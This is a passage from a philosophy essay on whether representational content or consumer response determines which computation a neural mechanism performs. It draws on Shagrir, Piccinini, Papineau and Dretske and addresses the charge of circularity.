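Someone could still describe the first switch as computing OR by counting low and middle as 1, since the output is then 1 if either input is 1. But "on only if both inputs are high" and "off if either input is not high" state the same fact, so the remaining choice is notational. This choice makes a real difference only when the wiring outside the device changes, as in Shagrir's touch-sensor example.

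The solution does not work if the consumer has no threshold. Neurons and muscles can both respond in many degrees. An arm that moves a little for middle output and a lot for high output responds differently to all three levels, so it does not group them into two. The three-valued function then describes the mechanism best. We may still be able to group the levels by what the movements achieve. If small and large movements both help the animal only when there is an orange in front of it, perhaps because oranges vary in distance, there is a reason to count middle and high together.

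On Papineau's theory, both outputs would represent oranges, although they cause different movements. Shagrir could say that this shared content makes the computation OR. Piccinini could reply that the function of the movements, which is to get oranges, makes it OR. Both philosophers would be relying on the same facts about the animal and its surroundings. Shagrir accepts that such facts may explain content without further mention of it, but he does not think this defeats his view, because the computation would still depend on content.

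Either view requires the same experiments, which must establish how the consumer responds to intermediate levels of activity and which differences in its response affect whether the animal succeeds. Neither a decoder nor a complete wiring diagram of the producer would provide this information.

### Is the explanation circular?

Many philosophers hope to explain how brain states get their content by describing the computations the brain performs. Piccinini also objects to letting content select the computation because that would make this explanation circular. Shagrir agrees that it would, unless the theory also explains content in terms that mention neither content nor the mind.

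Papineau's theory meets this condition in simple cases. It derives content from a consumer's response and the circumstances in which that response helps the animal, without first knowing whether the producer computes AND or OR. Dretske's theory likewise begins with what a state indicated while the animal was learning, not with a computation.

Circularity is more likely in Gauthier and Ivanova's demand that researchers specify the consumer's task. If a neuroscientist describes the task as "working out the meaning of the sentence", the description already assumes that the consumer's states have a particular kind of content, so it can't help establish that content. The neuroscientist can avoid this problem by describing the task in terms of what a reader can then do, such as follow an instruction correctly.

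Vision is harder, because most consumers in the visual system produce further representations. In Papineau's example, a signal represents an edge because later mechanisms use it to represent an object. This explanation isn't circular as long as the chain of uses eventually leads to a movement. But V1 and V4 send signals to each other, so each is a consumer of the other's activity. If the content in each area depends on how the other uses it, neither content can be determined first. An experimenter would have to work out both contents together, from what the animal does when the signals between the areas change.
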